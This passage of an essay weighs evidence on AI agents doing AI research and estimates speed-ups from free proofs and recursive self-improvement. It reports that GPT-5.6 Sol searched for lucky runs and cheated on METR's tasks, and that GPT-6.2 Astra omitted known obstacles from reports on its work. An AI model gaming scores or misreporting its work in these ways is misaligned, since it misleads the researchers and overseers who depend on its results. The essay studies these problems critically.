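The agents also had plenty of warning. The review copies, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. They found many of the same faults that human experts later did, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the core team's own account, describes this as doubling down on unpromising directions.

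The design may have encouraged the negative papers, because the agents had to submit something. By contrast, Aletheia, the DeepMind system that writes proofs in prose, can report that it found no solution. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the design may have had this effect, but think a human researcher would have tried something else while there was still time.

To check that the result did not depend on one model, they gave the question about detectors to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Sol found real data, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial data, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

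Neither Opus 4.8 nor Sol faked results in the shadow evaluations. Both reported negative findings when they could have invented positive ones. In InnovationEval, however, Sol searched for lucky runs, possibly because it had a score to raise there, whereas a person would read the papers in the shadow evaluations. With so few runs, the difference could also be chance.

Kirgis and colleagues could not include Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also explain part of its failure in InnovationEval, so Sol's 15 percent is better evidence than Fable 5's zero. The shadow evaluations may also be biased, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into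 superintelligence. They have published the reviews and, for one of the two papers, the agent's logs, so that others can reach their own conclusions.

InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations cover three research questions, and agents failed at all three. In October, OpenAI released about one family of mathematical results for every eleven problems it had posed. If agents succeeded at machine learning questions at that rate, they would fail all three about 75 percent of the time. Three failures are therefore not much evidence that AI is worse at AI research than at open mathematical problems. The difficulty of the questions is better evidence, because people had already answered all three, while some of the mathematical problems had gone unsolved for decades.

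### Races with a fixed score

Agents do much better when a program can compute the score. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases. In 2026, Prime Intellect had agents search through many training configurations for a NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, and they beat the human baseline. Keller Jordan tested Muon in a similar race. In another study, agents outdid human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. AlphaEvolve's faster routines for Google's chips are a similar case, since they could be scored by timing them.

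Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch is the simplest example of this. An agent changes the training code of a small transformer, trains it briefly, measures the error or the efficiency, and repeats the loop many times. The researcher with the new normalization layer could hand over most of her project to such an agent. She would give it her training code and the RMSNorm version as a baseline, and it could try dozens of other layers overnight.

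Much of the past progress in language models seems to have come from better training text, and testing a new way to filter web pages on a small model is a task with a fixed score. Agents that can only improve a given score might therefore be able to do a large part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the development of the strongest models depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

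In July, OpenAI described a larger task of this kind. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model, Luna, after Luna's initial training on text. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the models doesn't mention this work.

A fixed score helps only if the agent can't reach it by cheating. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither number reliable, but it did conclude that Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible.

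### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

The largest collections of data on AI doing AI research come from the companies that build the models, and outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

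The rate also depends on the kind of task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists two figures, for answering questions and for building environments, that complete the picture:

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
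| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 percent |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25 percent |

OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", and it also appears across broader categories of tasks. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

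A research project contains many tasks of a few hours each. If an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each task and nobody steps in, it will complete five in a row about 2 percent of the time. An agent can therefore be very useful to a researcher who checks its work after every task but nearly useless alone. This would reconcile OpenAI's figures with the failures in the two outside tests.

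OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. Asked separately about staff, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer as an assistant and a model from 2024 (Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)).

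They were less impressed by the agents' judgment, complaining of poor research taste and low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. TechRadar adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of the ideas and said that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the report, researchers on post-training and safety still credited people with every idea. But those on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had found key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

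The agents that helped build GPT-6 Astra ran on its predecessors, so the fact that people supplied its ideas is not evidence of what GPT-6 Astra itself can do. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence, because its developers could presumably use GPT-6 Astra while they worked on it. OpenAI's staff also credit a machine with part of an idea for GPT-6.2 Astra, which they did not do for GPT-6 Astra. One pre-training researcher still claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

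Earlier figures from OpenAI are consistent with this. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It reported that its agents' work had grown since January in every phase of research, from choosing directions to communicating results, although high-level planning remained rare (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)). Writing code was by far the most common use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*.

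Anthropic uses similar evidence. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its June post *When AI Builds Itself* cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, as evidence of self-improvement. A language model judged whether each session succeeded. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents they rate. Ratings that are consistently too generous would still show the right trend, so the rise in success rates is more believable than the rates themselves, provided each company kept rating the same kinds of work in the same way.

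### The cost of a check

Differences in the compute and time needed to check an attempt explain much of this pattern. InnovationEval scored each attempt with a number, as the races did, but each score took far more compute. Suppose one training run takes 50 GPU-hours and the agent has 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 60 runs. If it needs three runs of each version to tell an improvement from luck, it can test 20 versions, and it will use up some of those on fixing its own bugs. A prover can test 20 versions of a lemma before the first training run has loaded its data.

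Training a model to do open-ended research is even harder, because no program can score whether a paper answers its question. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, their verdicts could serve as rewards, and agents might improve quickly. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The same reviewers would also need to be tested on good papers.

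OpenAI's table doesn't fit this explanation well. Code for running and serving models is fairly easy to check, since a program can test its answers and its speed. Yet agents succeeded at only 25 percent of these tasks, compared with 72 percent of technical questions, whose answers no program can check. One likely reason is that a technical question can be answered on its own, while code for serving a model has to work with a large existing system that the agent only partly knows. AlphaEvolve succeeded at similar code because engineers had isolated one small routine, written a test for it and let the system try many versions. OpenAI's figures show how often agents finished the whole task without help.

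An easy check therefore helps most after somebody has found a part of the problem that can be studied separately and chosen the right way to score it. In the earlier example of removing duplicate web pages, an agent could compare a hundred ways of filtering the text if the team told it which error to measure, on which pages and with how large a model. If that model were too small to predict how larger ones behave, the agent would find the best filter for the small model, which might not be the best for the larger ones. Making these choices well takes the kind of judgment that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. The agent looking for a detector ran its experiments correctly, but it chose artificial data that couldn't answer the question.

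Mathematicians also have to choose good problems and definitions, but someone else has usually done this before a prover starts work. An expert-vetted formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been in Lean's library for years. In machine learning, an agent asked "Can a detector warn that new records differ from old ones?" must decide for itself what counts as different, which records to use and how reliable a warning must be.

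### Newer models

Both outside tests lag behind the mathematical results. Leaving out tests where the model had already seen the answer or its developer had restricted it for such work, the strongest model either team tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026.

Astra is about three and a half months ahead of Sol at the recent pace of Epoch's index, and its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Neither test included the unreleased OpenAI models behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts, and both predate the Riemann proof. OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so a test of June's models could easily underestimate November's.

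The budgets also differed. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes and had staff steer the agents, whereas InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations gave each agent a few thousand dollars and let it work without help. More money might have helped in InnovationEval, but probably not much in the shadow evaluations, where Opus 4.8 left most of its credit unspent. Mathematics has not always needed a large budget either, since the ten mathematical results of August cost only about $2,000 to find, not counting failures.

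GPT-6.2 Astra will be a harder case for skeptics. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Epoch had to correct for such omissions by hand in InnovationEval. They matter more as agents take on longer projects, because a researcher who gets a misleading report may build on it for weeks.

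The newest models are hard to test fairly on AI research. An open mathematical problem has no published solution for a model to memorize, but Epoch needs a new invention each time the old one gets into the training data. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem by using unpublished papers, and they plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more of them. Grading takes each paper's authors days, so these results will probably keep appearing months after the models are released.

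## How much faster would AI research go if proofs were free?

GPT-5.6 Sol can prove results about groups that nobody knew until this year, but it can't yet run an AI research project well on its own. Its skill at proofs might save time for the people who run such projects. To estimate how much, suppose researchers could get any proof or derivation instantly and for free, and nothing else about their work changed.

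### Counting working days

Suppose the team removing duplicate web pages spends 20 working days on the project. It spends one day on mathematics, such as working out how many training runs it needs to tell a 2 percent improvement from luck. It spends seven days writing and debugging code, and the other twelve choosing the idea, looking after the runs, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. If the mathematics took no time, the project would take 19 days, so the team would work 20/19, or about 1.05, times as fast.

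If mathematics takes a share p of the work, doing it instantly speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 1.11 when p is 10 percent and 1.43 when p is 30 percent. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only one part gets faster. Here, mathematical superintelligence would add little. With mathematics at 5 percent of the team's work, a prover that did it ten times as fast as a person would make the project 1.047 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would raise that only to 1.053.

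No survey seems to have asked AI researchers how much of their time they spend on proofs, so p has to be a guess, and probably a low one. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory of deep learning, concede that theory plays little role in the field's daily practice. None of the five kinds of work in OpenAI's table of agent success rates is proving theorems, although some technical questions may need a derivation. Five percent seems reasonable for a team that trains language models. Thirty percent might suit the few groups that design optimizers like Muon.

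Automating the coding would save more time than automating the proofs. Without the seven days of coding, the team would work 1.54 times as fast, and without the day of mathematics as well, 1.67 times. Once the coding is automated, the mathematics takes one of 13 remaining days instead of one of 20, so removing it makes the team 8 percent faster instead of 5. Automating proofs therefore helps a little more when a team has already automated the rest of its work, though a model that could do all its coding could probably do most of its derivations too.

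These figures assume that the team does as much of each kind of work as before, but people usually do more of a task when it becomes faster. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. As a simplified example, suppose coding was a third of the job. Researchers who wrote the same amount of code eight times as fast would become 1.41 times as productive. If they instead wrote eight times as much code, and their output rose with the cube root of the code they wrote, they would become twice as productive.

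Free proofs could have a similar effect, since researchers would ask for derivations they now skip because each would take a week. But the extra proofs would help only with questions a proof can answer, and the team's main question, whether removing duplicates lowers the error, isn't one of them.

Surveys have measured the effect of AI help overall, but not of proofs separately. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR is wary of these numbers. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

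### Adding the experiments

A team that works faster wants to run more experiments, but its laboratory has only so many chips. If the chips are already busy, code that is ready a week early just waits in a queue. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a formula:

R = (½·L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the amount of research, L is the researchers' work and K is the compute for experiments, with each set to 1 today. The two coefficients of ½ give work and compute equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, unlimited work produces unlimited research even with a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, the number of chips limits how much research is possible, however much work researchers do.

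When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/L + 1/K). Doubling the researchers' work then gives 1.33 times as much research, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.82 times as much. Without more chips, research can at most double, because 1/L can't fall below zero. The last column of the table applies this version of the formula to the earlier speed-ups.

| What becomes free | Share of researchers' time | Researchers' speed-up | Research speed-up with the same chips |
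|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Proofs | 10 percent | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Proofs | 30 percent | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Proofs and coding | 40 percent | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| All of the researchers' work | 100 percent | Unlimited | 2 |

For a typical team, then, free proofs would speed up research by about 3 percent. Because the formula treats work and compute alike, about 5 percent more chips would do the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it grows by 5 percent in about 16 days.

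Laboratory budgets suggest a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends efficiently, we can work out how much a little more of an input would add from that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. Making researchers 5 percent more productive would then add a little under 2 percent to the laboratory's research.

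METR has data on a much smaller scale, from the NanoGPT speedrun. It gave AI agents constant access to a set of graphics processors and let them search for ways to train the small model faster. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so if the agents' thinking had cost nothing, the same money would have paid for only 1.11 to 1.43 times as many runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would spend less on experiments. Even the best agents were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,000. METR estimates that a person needs roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1 percent improvement.

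### Two estimates from the same data

The value of 0.5 for σ is only an illustration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure its actual value at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. From this strong response to price, they estimated σ at 2.58. With that elasticity, ten times as much thought would produce 4.6 times as much research, and the gain from more thought would have no upper limit.

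They then counted experiments instead of compute, reasoning that researchers learn mostly from tests close to the size of the best current models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which the formula doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra thought adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to pay, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much of it per employee. The laboratory seems very willing to replace people with compute. Now suppose that training its best models now also takes 380 times as much compute. The laboratory can run the same number of full-size experiments per employee as before, but each one costs 38 times as much relative to a salary. It paid this higher price instead of running fewer experiments,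 so researchers seem unable to replace experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently.

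The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that chips limit how much research can speed up.

Economists haven't settled the matter since. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that all have to be done, with AI taking over more of them as it improves, but it leaves a shortage of compute for experiments to future work. The disagreement has little effect on the value of free proofs. If researchers spend 5 percent of their time on proofs, the gain ranges from nothing when compute is the only obstacle to 5 percent when compute is no obstacle.

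### Theory that replaces experiments

The calculation so far counts only the researchers' time that proofs would save. A theorem would also save compute if it showed the team which experiments it could skip. If theory let a team skip one experiment in ten without learning any less, the team would get 1.11 times as much research from its chips, and with σ at 0.5 research would speed up by 5 percent. That is nearly twice what the team would gain from no longer having to do its own mathematics. If theory halved the number of experiments a laboratory needed, the maximum speedup from unlimited thought would rise from 2 times to 4 times.

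In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a laboratory that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of its best models can run a thousand times as many. μP does something like this for learning rates. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate changes neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions for runaway progress. A single theory gives a laboratory a one-time gain, so mathematics could keep speeding up research only if it kept producing theories that let ever smaller experiments replace large ones.

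Some people who replied to Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* expect this kind of gain. One thought a superhuman mathematician could help experts build a theory of deep learning, and so replace "brute-force experimentation" with "principled design". They suggested the theory might lead to better optimizers, or make it practical to train networks that work more like the brain.

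Another commenter argued that people in some industries may already be able to state their problems exactly, but they build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. Suppose a prototype takes six months and costs $50,000. If a machine could solve any exactly stated problem, the company might get through dozens of designs a day for $1,000. The commenter couldn't name such an industry but thought there was a decent chance that some exist.

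Most of machine learning isn't yet a precisely stated math problem, because nobody can say exactly what text a language model will face. The closest thing is a simplified network in which a researcher could compare normalization layers, and it would help only if it ranked the layers in the same order as a real network does.

A different argument for a large effect depends on skills that develop alongside theorem proving. The commenter who guessed that automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast was imagining a system that was superhuman at everything quick and easy to check. Another commenter argued that, because proofs correspond to programs, a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition. If that is right, free proofs bring free code, and the relevant row of the table is the one for proofs and coding. But the correspondence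 only covers programs with exact specifications, and the team spends much of its seven days finding out why a training run went wrong.

A threefold speed-up is also hard to reach with the same chips. If σ is 0.5 and compute and thought have equal weights, even unlimited thought only doubles the speed. Tripling it would require compute to have a weight of a third or less, or researchers to be better at replacing experiments with thought than a σ of 0.5 implies. Both are possible, and the commenter expected some small experiments to predict the results of larger ones well enough to help.

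Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that may happen if AI mostly speeds up work that is quick to check. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to routines that an AI can test in seconds, and the other half depends on the model's architecture, which takes large experiments to improve. Even if the AI cut the compute for the routines to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, and progress would then stall. The routines also have limits, because one that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. While it lasted, the growth spurt would look like the start of runaway progress.

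### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic and dates from November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

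METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it has lasted.

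The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other laboratories' models included. The estimate also relies on three unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

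Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. The finding still surprised informed people. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had taken the prospect of automated AI research seriously, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

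METR's report also supports the idea that experiments limit how fast research can go, although METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only about doubled. In the formula with σ at 0.5, multiplying the researchers' work by 12 gives 1.85 times as much research. The match is probably luck, because the 12 is a self-reported figure from informal polls, the laboratory's compute was growing too, and σ could be quite different from 0.5.

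This acceleration is not evidence that theorem proving caused it, since it began about a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and came mostly from people using AI as a research assistant. Mathematics may have contributed more to an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted scores not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Developers trained these models partly on mathematical problems with checkable answers, so mathematics may have sped up AI progress as training material. The formula for free proofs doesn't include this effect.

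Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI assistance doubles the pace at which its models improve. In August the company judged that it hadn't met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10, in a filing with financial regulators, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had concluded in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents don't conflict, but the filing is partly a forecast.

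### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of AI research could be a one-off gain or the start of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating in this second way, even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

The calculation starts from Epoch's data, in which making training 1 percent more efficient is worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also assumes, from past growth rates, that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes training about 1 percent more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, a 0.065-point gain must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per full point.

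To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out when coding agents were new and of doubtful value. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

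Nine percent is three-fifths of what it would take to keep the gains from shrinking each round. If a discovery made training 10 percent more efficient, the better models would help researchers find a further gain of about 6 percent, then one of 3.6 percent, and so on, for a substantial total of about 25 percent.

In the same model, a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At a strength of 0.5, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without the loop and stays at that speed, as long as the number of researchers and chips keeps growing as before. A speed-up of 1.7 to 1.9, as at Anthropic, corresponds to a strength between 0.4 and 0.5. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

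The loop has probably become stronger since. Anthropic's employees reported about twice as large a productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, the loop would pass the 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model scored less than five points higher. But research effort includes experiments as well as employees' work. With σ at 0.5, going from 6 to 12 times the work increases research by only 8 percent, which would pass the threshold only if the two models were about half a point apart. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends, like the value of free thought, on how far researchers can do without more chips, which is unknown.

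The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he wrote that it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. If he measures strength in the same way, his estimate would mean that AI makes progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with METR's report two months later. Naam says that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

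Better data on the pace of AI research may be coming. At the end of November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token after its first stage of training. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figures and suggested using them to judge how fast the industry is moving. Such figures would be harder to distort than employees' estimates of their own productivity, but they would leave out what models learn in later training, including most of their skill at proofs.
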